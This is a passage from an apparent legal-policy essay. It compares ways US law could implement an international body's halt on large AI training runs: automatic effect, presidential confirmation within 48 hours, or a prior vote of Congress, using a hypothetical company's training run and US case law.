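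A compromise is to let a new limit take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a law against it. The Supreme Court approved this method in 1941 for new rules of court procedure, and in 1973 Congress used it to delay proposed rules of evidence, which it later rewrote. Other countries would find this more reassuring, because inaction by Congress would no longer block the change. But the international body would again be writing the rule, and a President who favoured the new limit could veto a bill to stop it.

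### Reasons and court review

Affected companies should be able to read the halt order, learn the reasons for it and challenge it in court. These rights meet the complaint that succeeded in *Kadi*, and they would probably help with due process in the United States. They also help justify the delegation. In *Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that officials can act under a statute without a new vote of Congress partly because courts can check whether they have stayed within it. An international body's order lacks that check unless the halt law provides one.

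Judicial review is useful only if the statute gives judges a standard to apply. Diamond points out that courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency is real, and that some emergency powers require only a declaration. A halt law that let the President confirm any halt he considered "appropriate" would leave Tamarack with little to argue. If the law required evidence of a stated danger, a judge could ask to see that evidence.

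None of this changes who made the decision, so a company with strong appeal rights may still be obeying a foreign order. Publishing reasons might also reveal the dangerous technique that prompted the halt, in which case a judge would have to read some of the evidence in private. If a court can suspend a halt on the first day, any company with good lawyers may be able to keep training, but if no court can suspend it for a month, Tamarack may win after its customers have left. Congress could allow suspension only for a clear error and promise compensation for other errors, which would shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

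### One decision under three laws

Suppose the halt body votes on day 0 to stop all training above 10²² operations, and the United States has no veto. Tamarack starts its week-long run of 5 × 10²³ operations that morning.

If the halt has automatic effect, the run becomes illegal immediately. A court might suspend the halt within days, but Congress would need longer. In 2019 the first resolution against the border emergency took 20 days to pass both chambers. Trump vetoed it the next day, and the attempt to override the veto failed 11 days later.

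If the law requires presidential confirmation and the President signs at the deadline, the run becomes illegal on day 2. By then Tamarack has completed about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, and it may have tried to speed up the run or move it abroad. Congress could forbid such steps during the 48 hours, but that ban would itself take effect without an American decision.

If Congress must vote before a halt, Tamarack will almost certainly finish its run. The quicker of the two resolutions in 2019 took 17 days to pass both chambers. Under the Act's deadlines, the second chamber votes by day 36, and the President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign. By day 36, Tamarack could have completed five such runs in a row. Legislatures can move faster in a crisis. Britain's Parliament passed its temporary asset-freezing law five days after ministers introduced it. But British ministers usually control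 the House of Commons, and no American leader controls both chambers that way.

| Design | Training becomes unlawful | Who can stop the halt | What China would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | Day 0 | Nobody at home beforehand; afterwards a court, or Congress with the President's signature or two-thirds of both chambers | An immediate American ban that a judge might soon suspend |
| Presidential confirmation | By day 2 | The President, by refusing; afterwards the President, a court or Congress | Two days of doubt, then a signed order or an open refusal |
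| Prior vote of Congress | About day 17 at the pace of 2019; day 36 or later under the Act's deadlines | Either chamber by not voting, or the President by veto | Weeks of lawful American training, with no certainty that it will end |

### Can other countries trust a promise with a way out?

The case against a right to refuse is that a promise to halt is valuable because it binds governments when they would rather not keep it. Each country stops because it expects its rivals to stop. An American President would face pressure from companies, investors and perhaps generals to keep going, especially if a Chinese company were close behind. China would know this when it decided whether to sign, and might demand the same right for itself. The IEA can let Norway refuse to share its oil because the other members cannot refuse, but a halt that both leading AI powers may refuse would protect nobody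 if either did.

The argument for letting the President confirm or reject a halt is that the halt would be more likely to survive in court. If American law followed the body's decisions automatically, Tamarack would sue on the first day, and a judge might suspend the halt while Chinese computers stood idle. No diplomat could promise otherwise, and China's lawyers could see the risk in *Carter Coal* and *Panama Refining*, in which the Supreme Court struck down delegations of legislative power. A halt that the President had confirmed under a clear standard would be much harder to overturn, so China might reasonably prefer a promise that depends on one known person to a stricter promise that could collapse in court. Other countries already accept something similar for Security Council sanctions, which bind Americans only after a presidential order.

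The record of the National Emergencies Act supports this second argument. Congress's failure to end emergencies, which worries people who want to control presidents, would reassure a foreign government. Once a President had confirmed a halt, Congress probably could not end it early against his wishes. The halt would be most vulnerable in its first two days and after the next election, when a new President could withdraw the confirmation. A lapse clause would give up much of this stability in return for a regular vote.

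A treaty can also reduce the harm that a refusal does to others. It could make the halt binding in the United States and China only when both had confirmed it, with the same 48-hour deadline, so that neither stopped alone. If inspectors could see whether the largest data centres were running, each government would also rely less on the other's word. Neither measure helps if a President refuses a halt that was needed. An automatic law might have prevented that, but only if it survived in court. Courts seem likely to strike down an automatic halt to purely domestic training with no American veto, so confirmation within 48 hours is probably the better choice, even for a country that would prefer a firmer promise.
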